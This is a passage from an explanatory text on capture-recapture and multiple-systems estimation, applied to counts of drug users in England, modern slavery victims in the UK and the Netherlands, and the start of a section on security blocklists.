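Unlike the dead in Kosovo, Peru and Gaza, people who use heroin or crack cocaine may leave the population during a study year, by dying or going to prison, and the police forces, courts and clinics that record them routinely refer them to each other. Governments still use capture–recapture to count them, partly because household surveys seriously undercount such rare and stigmatised groups, as *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) points out.

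### Matching treatment, police and death records

The lists come from treatment clinics, the police, probation offices, prisons, hospitals and death registers, which record people because of their drug use. *Capturing crack cocaine use* (Hope, Hickman and Tilling, 2005) studied crack use in twelve London boroughs by linking lists of 2,905 people in specialist treatment, 1,188 from schemes that direct arrested drug users towards treatment, and 531 from emergency departments and a community survey.

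Analysts often have only partial identifying details for each person. In England they match records on initials, date of birth, sex and area of residence. A program compares pairs of records and calculates the probability that both belong to the same person. Agreement on date of birth counts for much more than agreement on sex, because two strangers are far less likely to have the same date of birth.

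Djennad, Jahr and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic linkage of multiple data sources for estimating prevalence*, applied this method to English records for 2018–19. They had 138,341 records from community treatment, 41,700 from prison treatment, 18,849 from probation and 2,368 of deaths from opiates or cocaine. They accepted pairs of records with a match probability of at least 85% and found 170,307 different people.

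The community treatment and prison lists had 17,544 people in common, but 3,813 of these matches were inexact. The Lincoln–Petersen estimator gives a total of about 329,000 using all the matches and about 420,000 using only the exact ones.

### England's official estimates

The newest official estimate for England is that 310,718 people aged 15 to 64 used opiates or crack cocaine in 2022–23 (95% interval 298,138 to 326,648), or 8.5 in every 1,000 people of that age. The Department of Health and Social Care and UK Health Security Agency published it in December 2025 in *Estimates of opiate and crack use in England 2022 to 2023*.

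The statisticians use three lists: community drug treatment records, combined police, probation and prison records, and drug-related deaths. They fit a single log-linear model to the inclusion patterns in all local authorities, with terms for age, sex, type of drug and injecting. Where a local authority has few cases, the model pulls its estimate towards the national average.

Djennad and colleagues found 170,307 people, about half the official estimate of 336,531 for the same year. The official model also uses police records, which they did not have, so the share of known cases was probably somewhat higher than half.

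The official method has changed twice since the first estimate for 2016–17:

| Year | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 313,971 | Original |
| 2016–17 | 324,840 | First revision |
| 2018–19 | 336,531 | First revision |
| 2019–20 | 341,032 | First revision |
| 2022–23 | 310,718 | Second revision |

Liverpool John Moores University's *Estimates of the prevalence of opiate use and/or crack cocaine use* (2018) describes the older approach, as used for 2014–15. Researchers combined capture–recapture with the multiple indicator method, which uses areas with a good capture–recapture estimate to predict the number of users elsewhere. The first revision replaced this with one model for the whole country and raised the 2016–17 figure by 10,869. The second revision fits data from several years together, leaves out the two years most affected by the pandemic, and models London separately.

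The agencies warn against comparing the 2022–23 figure with the earlier ones, and the London estimates show why. The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities and UK Health Security Agency's *Estimates of opiate and crack use in England 2016 to 2020* gave 66,953 users in London for 2019–20, and the new series gives 43,318 for 2022–23. That 35% drop accounts for more than three quarters of the apparent national fall, while the estimate for the rest of England fell by only about 2%. Some Londoners may have stopped using drugs, but the new London interval, 38,473 to 51,578, is far below the old figure, and neither the old interval nor the new one allows for a change of model.

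An earlier official estimate was also hard to reconcile with outside evidence. The capture–recapture estimate for 2004–05 was 327,466 users, 14% more than a 2001 study had found using a broader definition. Over the same period, according to *Validating estimates of problematic drug use in England*, drug-related deaths fell by 10% and the share of survey respondents who reported recently using a class A drug (the most tightly controlled category, which includes heroin and crack) fell by 14%.

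### When the police send people to treatment

In England the police and probation service refer drug users to treatment. Someone who reaches a clinic this way appears on both the criminal justice and treatment lists because of the referral, not because two sources found them independently. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such people "precaptured". They compare counting them as recaptures to netting fish, setting some aside, and counting those again as part of the second catch.

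The English treatment, arrest and probation lists for 2009–10 included 192,551 different people, 173,673 of whom were in treatment.

| People on | In treatment | Not in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest and probation lists | 1,868 | 349 |
| Arrest list only | 3,123 | 4,491 |
| Probation list only | 21,633 | 14,038 |
| Neither | 147,049 | unknown |

Four log-linear models reproduce all seven counts exactly. They differ only in the assumption that supplies the eighth.

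| Identifying assumption | Dark figure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 |
| There is no three-list interaction | 734,500 | 927,000 |

The last assumption, which is the standard one, is that arrest and probation are as strongly associated outside treatment as within it. Among people in treatment, the odds of being on probation were about 4.1 times as high for those who had been arrested as for the rest, so the 180,600 in the second row is multiplied by 4.1. The resulting total would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack, which experts considered infeasible and neither treatment surveys nor drug deaths supported.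 When Jones and colleagues added prison records as a fourth list, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible 1,614,000.

### Testing the models on populations of known size

To test how referrals between lists affect these models, Jones and colleagues simulated two populations of 200,000 people. In the first, list A included 40% of the population, list B 10% and list C 20%, all independently. Then 20% of the people on list A and 30% of those on list B were referred to list C.

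To stay off list C, a person had to avoid being found by C directly, referred by A or referred by B. These are separate chances that multiply, so A and B remain independent among people who are not on C. In that group, 46,312 people were on A only, 6,714 on B only and 3,637 on both, which gives a dark figure of

46,312 × 6,714 / 3,637 ≈ 85,500.

The true number was 86,595.

Among the people on C, however, fewer were on both A and B than independence would predict, because people referred by A were already on C and did not need B to get there. In this group, the odds of being on B were 0.71 times as high for people on A as for people not on A. The standard model applies this factor to everyone else as well, which lowers the estimated dark figure to 60,400 and the estimated total to 173,800. The 95% interval for the total, 170,300 to 177,600, is far below the true total.

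Referral of this kind always makes the standard estimate too low, so on its own it cannot explain the 927,000 for England. In the second simulation, people on the first list tended to be missing from the second, people on the second tended to be on the third, and a fifth of the people on the third were referred to the first if they were not already on it. The standard model now gave 306,500, which was far too high. The other three models that fitted perfectly gave 152,600, 181,200 and 877,400, and none of their intervals contained the true 200,000. A model that treated all three lists as independent gave 199,900, but only by accident, and it fitted the counts so badly that any analyst would have rejected it.

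Jones and colleagues then modelled the events directly, with one probability for each kind of discovery and another for the referral. The model's estimate was 199,800, with an interval of 197,900 to 201,700. But they knew which model to write because they had built the population themselves. The correct model fits the seven counts no better than the wrong ones, so a researcher with real data has to learn the structure from people who run the services.

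They thought none of the four models was right for the real English lists. For instance, the model that allows both the police and the probation service to refer people to treatment leaves out the ordinary tendency of people who are arrested to also be on probation. They recommend choosing lists from services that do not refer people to each other. Where this is impossible, they advise recording who referred each person, or the date of each record, so that analysts can remove likely precaptures before counting the overlap.

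### Removing referrals in Bristol

The 2015 study applied this remedy to people in Bristol who had ever injected drugs and who used opiates or crack in 2011. Three services shared one database, which recorded full names, aliases and the source of each referral. Treatment services had seen 2,276 of these people, a needle exchange 285, and a criminal justice team 418. Together they had seen 2,450 different people.

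The researchers repeated the analysis with four versions of the treatment list:

| Treatment list | People on it | People on any list | Estimates from the best-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,276 | 2,450 | 2,740 to 6,890 |
| Without referrals from the criminal justice team | 2,189 | 2,418 | 3,070 to 5,320 |
| New patients only | 674 | 1,089 | 2,490 to 2,920 |
| New patients, without those referrals | 573 | 1,066 | 2,350 |

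Removing the 87 referred people narrowed the range, but removing long-term patients narrowed it more. Long-term patients may lead steadier lives and have less contact with the police or the needle exchange. They therefore have different chances of appearing on the other two lists than new patients do, and this heterogeneity would remain even if nobody referred anyone.

The estimate of 2,350 cannot be the total, because the services already had records of 2,450 people. It describes a population of people like the new patients. Allowing the chances of being listed to differ by age and sex did not change the estimate, but also accounting for unstable housing raised it to 2,690, with an interval of 2,360 to 3,140. National studies rarely have such information.

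The final model used the number of known people in each age and sex group as a minimum. One of the models that had fitted well fell below this minimum for women aged 35 to 64, estimating 170 when the services knew of at least 300. The final model also used drug deaths as outside evidence, and gave an estimate of 2,770, with an interval of 2,570 to 3,110. The official estimate for people who inject drugs in Bristol that year had been 1,500. Part of the gap may come from the Bristol study's broad definition, which included people who had stopped injecting.

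### Dividing deaths by a death rate

The deaths entered the Bristol study through the multiplier method, a common alternative to capture–recapture. Flynn and Gustafson (2025), in *Leveraging Relational Evidence*, give its basic form as

population = known count / share of the population that the count covers.

In 2011, 15 people in Bristol died of poisoning involving opiates or crack. The researchers expected 5.7 such deaths per 1,000 users a year in Bristol, based on a large English study that followed people who inject drugs and linked them to the death register. Dividing 15 by 0.0057 gives about 2,630 users. The full calculation, which also allows for chance in both numbers, gave an estimate of 2,570, with an interval of 1,330 to 4,730.

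Capture–recapture on the complete Bristol lists had given estimates from 2,740 to 6,890. The deaths make the highest of these unlikely, but they cannot rule out the estimate of 4,510 from one of the equally good models. The deaths are more useful for checking the order of magnitude than for choosing between neighbouring estimates.

The multiplier method needs no overlap between lists, so referrals from the police to a clinic do not distort it directly. It requires a complete count, the same definition of a user in both numbers, and a share that comes from a representative group. The last requirement is hard to meet with deaths, because researchers usually measure death rates among people whom clinics or the police already know, and hidden users may face a different risk. If the true rate across all users in Bristol were 3 per 1,000 instead of 5.7, the same 15 deaths would imply 5,000 people.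 A more poisonous drug supply would also raise the number of deaths, and an investigator who kept using the old rate would mistake the change for growth in the population.

*Estimating the prevalence of problem drug use from drug-related mortality data* (Jones, Harris and colleagues, 2020) addresses some of these weaknesses by linking a large group of known users to death registers. Flynn and Gustafson combine several multipliers, such as one based on deaths and one based on treatment, and give more weight to those that vary less, which reduces chance error. However, a multiplier estimated from an unrepresentative group can vary little and still be wrong.

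### Lists that record people as they leave

An investigator can treat deaths as another list, as England's statisticians do, instead of dividing them by a rate. A death register is an absorbing list, meaning it records people as they leave the population. Someone who dies in March cannot enter treatment in October. A long prison sentence similarly keeps people off the lists of clinics and needle exchanges outside prison.

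Suppose that 10,000 people use heroin at the start of a year. Each has a 50% chance of entering treatment if they live through the whole year, and 1,000 die during the year at a steady rate that treatment does not change. Of the 9,000 survivors, 4,500 enter treatment. Those who die have only about half a year on average to enter treatment, and about 274 do. The treatment list therefore has 4,774 names, the death list has 1,000, and 274 are on both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is about 17,400, which is 74% too high.

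The overlap in this example is small because the people on the death list had less time to appear on any other list. No clinic turned anyone away, and treatment had no effect on the risk of death.

### A model of how people reach the lists

In *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data* (May 2026), Schaller, Titman and McCrea deal with this by modelling how the lists fill up over the year. In a Markov chain, a person moves between states, and the chance of the next move depends only on the present state. "Continuous-time" means that a move can happen at any moment.

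A person's state is the set of lists they are on so far. Everyone starts the year on none, and each move adds one list. With three lists there are eight states, one for each inclusion pattern.

Each list has a rate, λ, at which people join it. Over a full year at a constant rate λ, a person has a 1 − e^(−λ) chance of joining, so a rate of 0.69 gives the 50% chance of treatment in the example. An interaction, μ, multiplies the rate for people already on another list. If μ is 2 for arrest and treatment, people who have been arrested enter treatment at twice the usual rate. If μ is 1, being on one list does not change the rate of joining the other.

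With only a treatment list and a death list, the possible moves are

- from neither list to treatment, at rate λ_T
- from neither list to death, at rate λ_D
- from treatment to both lists, at rate μλ_D
- from death to both lists, at rate μλ_T.

Setting the last rate to zero makes the death list absorbing. With more lists, the rate of every move out of a state that includes death must also be zero.

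The rates form a table, Q. The matrix exponential of Q gives the probability that a person is in each state at the end of the year, counting every order and timing in which they could have reached it. Multiplying these probabilities by N gives the expected number of people with each inclusion pattern. The investigator then looks for the values of N, the rates and the interactions that best fit the observed counts, which doesn't require any dates. In the example above, the absorbing model with μ set to 1 fits the three counts exactly with a population of 10,000.

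If the lists are independent and none is absorbing, the model is equivalent to the log-linear one. It needs the same kind of identifying assumption, that the interaction among all the lists is 1. It also assumes that everyone without a record has the same rates, and that unrecorded departures from the population either don't occur or are balanced by unrecorded arrivals.

In the basic model, μ speeds up the arrest of people in treatment as much as the treatment of people who have been arrested. A model of referral would need a separate factor for each direction. Schaller and colleagues explain that this is possible with enough lists if some of the higher interactions are given up, but their tests of one-way influence cover only absorbing lists and lists that people must join in a fixed order. They also suggest giving lists different recording periods. For example, a capture–recapture study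 of opioid use disorder in Massachusetts by Barocas and colleagues covered January 2011 to December 2015, but one of its lists stopped in September 2015.

### How the new model performs

Schaller and colleagues tested the model on simulated populations of 500 to 5,000 people with four lists, one of them absorbing, and generated 500 data sets for each set of rates. The ordinary log-linear model tended to greatly overestimate the population, and its estimates varied widely. The Markov model's estimates varied least and were sometimes slightly too low. A simple fix, forcing the log-linear model to include an interaction between the absorbing list and each of the others, worked almost as well.

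The data came from the Markov model itself, which gave that model an advantage. More worryingly, in one scenario the usual score for comparing models was better for the ordinary log-linear model than for the correct absorbing model in almost 87% of the data sets. An investigator therefore needs to know that a list is absorbing, because the counts may not reveal it.

The main test on real data used 642 people in north-west England who had a first stroke between July 1994 and June 1995 and appeared on at least one of five lists, including death certificates. Three versions of the Markov model estimated totals of 777 to 816. The log-linear models estimated 997 to 1,016, which implies at least twice as many people missing from every list. Forcing in the interactions with the death list, which had worked well in the simulations, made almost no difference here. Most of the intervals overlap, and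 there is no independent count to show which model came closer.

A second test used drug-use records from the City of London, London's financial district, for 2018–19. The criminal justice list had 165 people and the treatment list had 23, with 11 on both, which gives a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 345. Schaller and colleagues divided the treatment list into people who had entered treatment and people who had also left it, since nobody can leave without entering. The best-scoring Markov model gave an estimate of 421, with an interval of 191 to 651 that includes the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. With only 11 people on both lists, the data were barely enough to distinguish between the two models.

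Dated records would allow a more direct approach. *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size* (Brown, Matechou and colleagues, 2026) follows foreign-born adults through Sweden's yearly registers. Its model estimates whether each person is present, abroad or dead in a given year, allowing for people who return from abroad and people who remain on a register after leaving the country. Sweden can do this because a personal identification number links each resident's records from year to year, whereas England's statisticians have to match drug users by their initials and date of birth.

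## Victims of modern slavery in the United Kingdom

Modern slavery is an umbrella term for practices such as forced labour, sexual exploitation and domestic servitude. Lists of victims usually have far fewer people in common than England's lists of drug users, which share thousands, though some of those matches result from referrals. With so little overlap, a few dozen matches can determine the estimate. In 2014 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in the country in 2013. The estimate formed part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

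A potential victim is someone an organisation has identified as possibly exploited, whether or not the authorities later confirm it. Only about 55% of potential victims in the UK eventually receive a positive decision, according to the biostatistician Sheila Bird, who commented on Silverman's 2020 paper re-examining the estimate.

### Six lists with few people in common

Silverman had produced the Home Office figure himself, using lists from local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, police forces, government bodies such as the Border Force, the public, and the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime. Together, the lists contain 2,744 people.

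| Number of lists a person is on | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2,492 | 90.8% |
| Two | 241 | 8.8% |
| Three | 10 | 0.4% |
| Four | 1 | 0.04% |

About 9% of the known victims are on more than one list, compared with 27% of the named victims in Kosovo. Of the 63 observable inclusion patterns, 38 are empty. Some commentators on the 2020 paper suspected that missed matches partly explained the small overlap. Silverman thought the main reason was that each list covers only a small part of the population, so overlaps between three or more lists are often empty by chance. For confidentiality, only the person who spent several weeks assembling the data saw more than the final counts, so outsiders cannot check the matching.

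Because the National Crime Agency resembles a police force, Silverman also merged its list with the police list. In this five-list version, 221 people are on more than one list.

### Adding interactions one at a time

Silverman chose a model by stepwise selection. He started with a log-linear model in which all the lists are independent, then considered adding interactions between pairs of lists, but not among three or more. At each step he looked for the interaction that most improved the Akaike information criterion, which adds two points per parameter to a measure of how badly the model fits, so lower scores are better. He kept the interaction if it also passed a significance test at the 5% level. He stopped when no interaction improved the score, or when the best one failed the significance test.

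With five lists, the procedure added six of the ten possible interactions and gave an estimate of 11,313 victims, with a 95% interval of 9,889 to 13,063. *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019), a critique of the estimate, reports that Silverman, Bales and Hesketh ran six such analyses with different sets of lists. The six estimates ranged from about 10,900 to 11,500, and the Home Office range is a rounded version of their intervals.

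The counts show where the estimate comes from. For a pair without an interaction, the dark figure is roughly (first list only) × (second list only) / (exactly those two), as with two independent lists, so each pair implies a figure of its own:

| Pair of lists | People on exactly these two | Dark figure if the pair is independent | Interaction in the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 15 | 1,667 | Yes |
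| Local authorities and police | 19 | 2,828 | Yes |
| Charities and police | 62 | 7,430 | No |
| Government and police | 76 | 9,099 | No |
| Local authorities and government | 3 | 12,510 | No |
| Charities and government | 19 | 16,936 | Yes |
| General public and government | 8 | 27,453 | Yes |
| General public and police | 11 | 28,584 | Yes |
| General public and charities | 1 | 146,308 | Yes |
| General public and local authorities | 0 | Infinite | No |

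Apart from the last pair, the procedure added interactions for the pairs with the lowest and highest dark figures and treated the pairs in the middle as independent. Combining the four pairs without an interaction reproduces the published estimate almost exactly. These pairs share 76 + 62 + 3 + 0 = 141 people. Multiplying the numbers on only one list for each pair, as in the formula, and adding the four products gives 1,206,804. Dividing this by 141 gives a dark figure of about 8,560, and adding the 2,744 known people gives a total of about 11,300.

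The estimate therefore depends on 141 people and on the assumption that these four pairs are the independent ones. The counts alone cannot justify that assumption. Police forces, border officials and charities may well refer victims to one another. If they do, the two largest overlaps in the table are inflated, and the estimate is too low.

### A second cluster of estimates

Silverman later tried different rules for adding interactions. He also dropped the general public's list, leaving four lists with 2,428 known people.

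| Rule for adding interactions | Six lists | Five lists | Four lists, without the general public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 12,200 | 13,400 | 10,700 |
| Significant at 5% (the original rule) | 11,400 | 11,300 | 11,000 |
| Significant at 0.1% | 14,200 | 14,200 | 12,000 |

The stricter rule gives a higher estimate than either the original rule or no interactions at all, probably because some interactions raise the estimate and others lower it. If there were 12,000 victims, chance would put about four people on both the local authorities' and the charities' lists, but 18 are on both. Allowing for this strong positive interaction raises the estimate. Chance would also put about 33 people on both the police's and the general public's lists, but only 11 are, and allowing for this negative interaction lowers the estimate. A strict test can keep the positive interaction while rejecting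 the negative one.

Silverman found much larger differences when he fitted all 1,024 models that have five lists and interactions only between pairs of lists. Most of the estimates were close to the original one, but a separate cluster was much higher. The ten best models by the Akaike criterion all gave estimates of 17,000 or less. The Bayesian information criterion has a larger penalty for each parameter, here 7.9 points instead of two, and its best model was in the high cluster. The software's default plot had hidden that cluster by leaving out extreme estimates.

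A different method, which averages over many models, also produced two peaks and an interval of 10,400 to 33,300. Paul Smith, a statistician at the University of Southampton, found that the best-supported models under the lower peak had several interactions involving the general public's list, while the one under the upper peak had only one, with the charities' list. That model leaves five pairs of lists without an interaction, and those pairs share just 41 people. The same calculation gives a dark figure of about 22,200 and a total of about 25,000.

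Joe Whittaker of Lancaster University argued that the higher estimates were false and arose because the fitting program had failed to converge. Silverman denied that his fits had failed to converge. A calculation by hand gives a similarly high total, so numerical failure cannot be the whole explanation. The higher estimates come from the very small overlaps between the general public's list and the others, and they disappear when that list is dropped.

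Silverman distrusts the list because reports from the public often lack the details needed for matching. Missed matches inflate an estimate, so this is a good reason to prefer the lower cluster. But the list may also reach different people. James Jackson, one of Whitehead's co-authors, pointed out that the public may notice victims who work in car washes but not those made to grow cannabis. In that case, the pairs involving the public's list give estimates that are too high. If the police and government bodies also tend to find the same kinds of victims, their pair gives an estimate that is too low. The true total would then lie between the two clusters.

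### Intervals that ignore the choice of model

Silverman used the same counts to choose the model and to calculate the published interval of 9,889 to 13,063. The interval allows for chance variation in the counts but not for uncertainty in the choice of model. Leaving out an interaction that fails a significance test sets it to exactly zero, although the failed test shows only that there are too few data to detect it. With sparse lists, even a fairly large interaction can fail the test.

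Whitehead and colleagues compare this with a practice that medical statisticians abandoned. In a crossover trial, each patient receives two treatments, one after the other, and the first may still be having an effect when the second begins. Statisticians used to test for this lingering effect and, if they found none, ignore it in the analysis. In 1989 P. Freeman showed that the resulting 95% intervals could have an interval coverage (the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value) as low as 56%.

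Whitehead and colleagues fitted all ten interactions between pairs of lists to avoid choosing among them. The estimate hardly changed, at 11,233, but the interval widened to 6,155–20,761. Once every pair has its own correction, the dark figure is determined by people on three or more lists instead of by the overlaps between pairs, and the five-list version has only seven such people.

They then tested both approaches on 10,000 sets of counts simulated from a model with all ten interactions, fitted to the UK counts with one small adjustment. The true dark figure was 8,432 in every set.

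| Method | Average estimate of the dark figure | Coverage of the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All ten interactions | 8,807 | 94.4% |
| Stepwise selection | 12,193 | 39.1% |

Stepwise selection overestimated the dark figure by 45% on average, and most of its intervals did not contain the true value. The simulated counts came from a model that fits the real ones, so the published interval cannot be assumed to have its stated coverage. The Home Office estimate was not necessarily 45% too high, however, because nobody knows whether the real population resembles the simulated one.

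### Allowing for three-list interactions

Fitting all ten two-list interactions still requires assuming that there are no three-list interactions. When Whitehead and colleagues tried to relax this assumption by including every two-list and three-list interaction, the estimated dark figure was zero. Replacing the empty counts with 0.1 gave an estimated total of 3,392, but the interval of 2,751 to 64,373 is too wide to be of much use.

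They also searched backward, starting with all the interactions and removing one at a time for as long as the Akaike score improved. The final model had nine interactions between pairs of lists and two among three lists. Its estimate was 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485, which does not overlap the interval from the original analysis. Searching forward with three-list interactions allowed would have led back to Silverman's model.

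The usual scores do not settle which model is better:

| | Stepwise model | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 11,313 | 5,552 |
| Parameters | 12 | 17 |
| Akaike criterion (lower is better) | 127.6 | 123.6 |
| Bayesian criterion (lower is better) | 198.6 | 224.2 |

The backward model scores better on the criterion Silverman originally used, while his own model does better on the one that favours simpler models. The interval of 4,407 to 7,485 also does not account for uncertainty in the choice of model, so it is no more reliable than the original.

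In a second simulation, Whitehead and colleagues generated data from a model with all the three-list interactions. The true dark figure was 648. The model with all two-list interactions gave an average estimate of 9,664, and 2% of its intervals contained the true value. Stepwise selection gave an average estimate of 12,782, and none of its 10,000 intervals contained the true value.

Silverman objected that this model had far too many parameters and implied an impossible population. He argued that the number of victims found in later years makes it clear that the dark figure for 2013 was not merely in the hundreds. His objection considerably weakens the second simulation, but it does not refute the backward search, which gives a dark figure of about 2,800.

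### The reply and the bootstrap

Six researchers defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). Bales had worked on the UK estimate, and three of the others had produced estimates for the Netherlands. According to their opponents' reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020), the six argued that the method was widely accepted, that choosing a simple model was a normal part of statistics, and that the critique would rule out statistical modelling altogether. They also argued that the simulation should have used a population in which the four interactions that Silverman left out really were absent.

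This last point is reasonable, because stepwise selection would probably do better in a population that suited it. Whitehead and colleagues answered that a method should work whichever interactions are present, since an investigator does not know beforehand which are absent. They also complained that the six had summarised their own findings without sharing the details.

Vincent had also worked on a partial remedy with Lax Chan and Silverman. Their bootstrap method draws known cases at random, with replacement, to make a new data set of the same size, then repeats the whole estimation, including the choice of interactions. Doing this a thousand times or more shows how much the estimate varies when the model can change too. For the UK, according to Silverman, the resulting interval is 9,300 to 14,300, which is wider than the original but much narrower than the interval from the model with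 all ten interactions. Merging the police lists or dropping the general public's list makes little difference to the bootstrap interval.

Chan, Silverman and Vincent tested intervals by simulation. Whitehead and colleagues report that ordinary intervals that ignored the choice of model had 61.4% coverage. The bootstrap intervals reached 90% in one example with 500 simulated data sets, which is still further below 95% than chance would explain with that many data sets. The example came from a model without three-list interactions. Repeating a search shows how unstable it is, but cannot reveal interactions that the search never considers.

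### Silverman's Bayesian method

Silverman's other remedy was to assume that most interactions are small. In a log-linear model, an interaction of 1 makes two lists share about 2.7 times as many people as independence would predict, and an interaction of −1 divides the number by 2.7. Silverman thought values far outside this range were unlikely, so he gave each interaction a bell-shaped prior distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.

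The method first fits all the interactions between pairs of lists, with a prior that pulls weakly supported ones towards zero. It then drops every interaction whose estimate is less than two standard deviations from zero and fits the model again. For the UK's six lists, this gives an estimate of 12,300 victims, with a 95% interval of 10,900 to 14,400. Merging the police lists raises the estimate to 13,200, and also dropping the general public's list lowers it to 11,800.

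The method gives fairly stable results when lists are merged or dropped, and it avoids the high cluster, which Silverman considered almost certainly spurious. It still chooses a single set of interactions before calculating the interval, and Serge Aleshin-Guendel, Mauricio Sadinle and Jon Wakefield of the University of Washington objected that this understates the uncertainty. Silverman agreed that it was better to keep many models when this was computationally feasible.

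Antony Overstall and Ruth King averaged over models with different interactions between pairs of lists, weighting each model by how well the data support it. With six lists, their central estimate was 12,200, almost the same as Silverman's, but the interval ran from 10,300 to 21,400. With five lists, the upper end of the interval was 30,300. The high cluster contributes to these intervals in proportion to its support in the data, whereas Silverman's method removes it.

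Stable estimates can also be inaccurate. Of Silverman's four examples, only the Kosovo killings have a later count to check against. His method gives 14,000 deaths, with an interval of 12,300 to 16,100. The Kosovo Memory Book lists 9,790 violent deaths for almost the same three months, far below the lower end. Changing the prior or the threshold leaves nearly all the estimates between 12,000 and 14,400. They are stable because they all assume no three-list interactions, which is inconsistent with the Kosovo counts. Silverman says that adding such interactions to his method would be straightforward, and that he left them out because so few slavery victims are on three or more lists. The UK counts therefore hold too little information about these interactions, so the estimate has to rely on the prior, and no amount of data can correct a prior that rules them out with certainty.

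### Two estimates for the Netherlands

Dutch researchers have also published conflicting estimates. In 2016, van Dijk and van der Heijden estimated that the Netherlands had 17,812 victims of human trafficking in 2014, with an interval of 14,026 to 23,874. A year later, they and Maarten Cruyff estimated the 2014 total at about 7,840, with an interval of 7,040 to 8,450. Whitehead and colleagues, who report both results, point out that the intervals are far apart, so at least one of them must be seriously misleading.

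The later study used data from 2010 to 2015 and included the victims' age, sex and type of exploitation. In a comment on Silverman's paper, van der Heijden and Cruyff argued that such details are essential, because accounting for them can remove the need for an interaction term between two lists.

Silverman had reanalysed the Dutch lists without these details. They contain 8,234 known victims over the six years, 95% of them on only one list. His stepwise procedure gave an estimated total of 60,300 with six lists, and 146,000 when he merged the two smallest lists into one. The Dutch researchers objected to merging lists on the basis of size alone, since the organisations behind them may have little in common. They instead dropped the border police list, because many people on it had been refused entry and never lived in the country.

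With the remaining five lists, models with different interactions between pairs of lists gave totals from about 20,000 to 70,000. The researchers then took the two best-scoring models, added the victims' sex, age, nationality and type of exploitation, and searched again for a better model. The two searches gave totals of 44,000 and 42,000, and the second matches their published total for the six years. That agreement is encouraging, but the same researchers used much the same data for both. The agreement also doesn't show that the remaining victims in each group were equally easy to find.

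Silverman replied that the Dutch data on individual characteristics were not public, so nobody else could verify the work. He also warned that dividing victims into smaller groups makes the overlaps even sparser. In the UK data, 252 people are on more than one list, so dividing them by sex and five types of exploitation would leave an average of about 25 in each group.

### What the UK should do now

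In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics advised against repeating the 2014 method, in a passage that Whitehead and colleagues quote. It cited changes in some of the data sources, the method's reliance on administrative records and problems with the statistical model. It chose to follow indicators such as criminal proceedings instead.

Whitehead and colleagues suggested that researchers stop estimating the dark figure and track the number of known victims instead. That number is easier to understand, but it can rise because exploitation has increased or because officials have become better at finding it. Potential victims referred to the National Referral Mechanism, the UK's system for identifying and supporting them, rose about 35-fold, from 552 in 2009 to 19,125 in 2024, but few people would conclude that modern slavery had grown that much. The 2024 figure also exceeds the top of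 the Home Office range for 2013. This does not prove that the range was too low, because the authorities now count more kinds of exploitation, and the system includes people who were exploited abroad.

These referral figures come from the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review by the Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham, where Silverman was working when he wrote his 2020 paper. The review found five estimates for the UK, ranging from 8,300 to 136,000. The anti-slavery organisation Walk Free produced both the lowest, in 2014, and the highest, in 2018, by extrapolating from household surveys, many of them in other countries. Its latest figure, for 2023, is 122,000. Another estimate, of 99,469, was based on a software search of police records in the West Midlands and scaled up to the whole country. The estimates vary partly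 because they define modern slavery differently. Walk Free includes forced marriage, for example, while the 2013 data mainly concerned foreign women in the sex trade.

The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's review nevertheless recommends multiple-systems estimation as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the total. It calls for a new estimate every three years, based on the National Referral Mechanism and on local authority records of victims who refused a referral. Many refuse because they fear detention or deportation. For particular kinds of exploitation, where the overlaps between lists may be too small, the review recommends surveys designed with survivors. It also proposes a shared data warehouse and maps of where the risk of exploitation is highest. Survivors whom the Rights Lab consulted were at first sceptical and worried that such projects take money from support,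 though some came to see more value in them.

Larger lists would probably help with the sparse overlaps. If more people appeared on three or more lists, investigators could estimate all the interactions between pairs of lists with less uncertainty and test some of the interactions among three lists. They would still have to make an assumption about the highest-order interaction, and the review's claim of least bias depends on that assumption being nearly right.

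The referral data are also not ready for use. If several organisations refer the same person, the Home Office merges the referrals into one record, which erases the overlaps that the method needs. The review recommends that the Home Office keep the referrals separate and record where each came from. Even then, an organisation has little reason to refer someone already in the system. This alone could make the overlaps small and the estimate too high.

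## Phishing sites, malware and web robots

Security researchers' lists can hold millions of entries, so they rarely face the shortage of data that affected the slavery estimates. The lists share enough entries to keep chance error small, but these shared entries are a tiny fraction of the lists. This could mean that the population is very large or that the lists are not samples of the same population.

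### Two blocklists as two samples

A blocklist is a list of IP addresses, domain names or web pages that its maintainer considers dangerous. Companies and email providers use blocklists to refuse connections automatically. An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet, and a domain name is a readable name, such as example.com, that leads to an IP address.

Some list compilers run honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, and list any address that tries to break in. Some study malicious software (malware) and record the servers it contacts. Others collect reports from people who have been attacked, or merge lists from many suppliers. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compare 47 lists of IP addresses (feeds) and warn that merging lists can erase the record of who found an entry and how.

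Two blocklists can take the place of two rounds of trapping. Suppose each has 10,000 addresses and 100 are on both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 10,000 × 10,000 / 100, or one million malicious addresses, with a standard error of about 10%.

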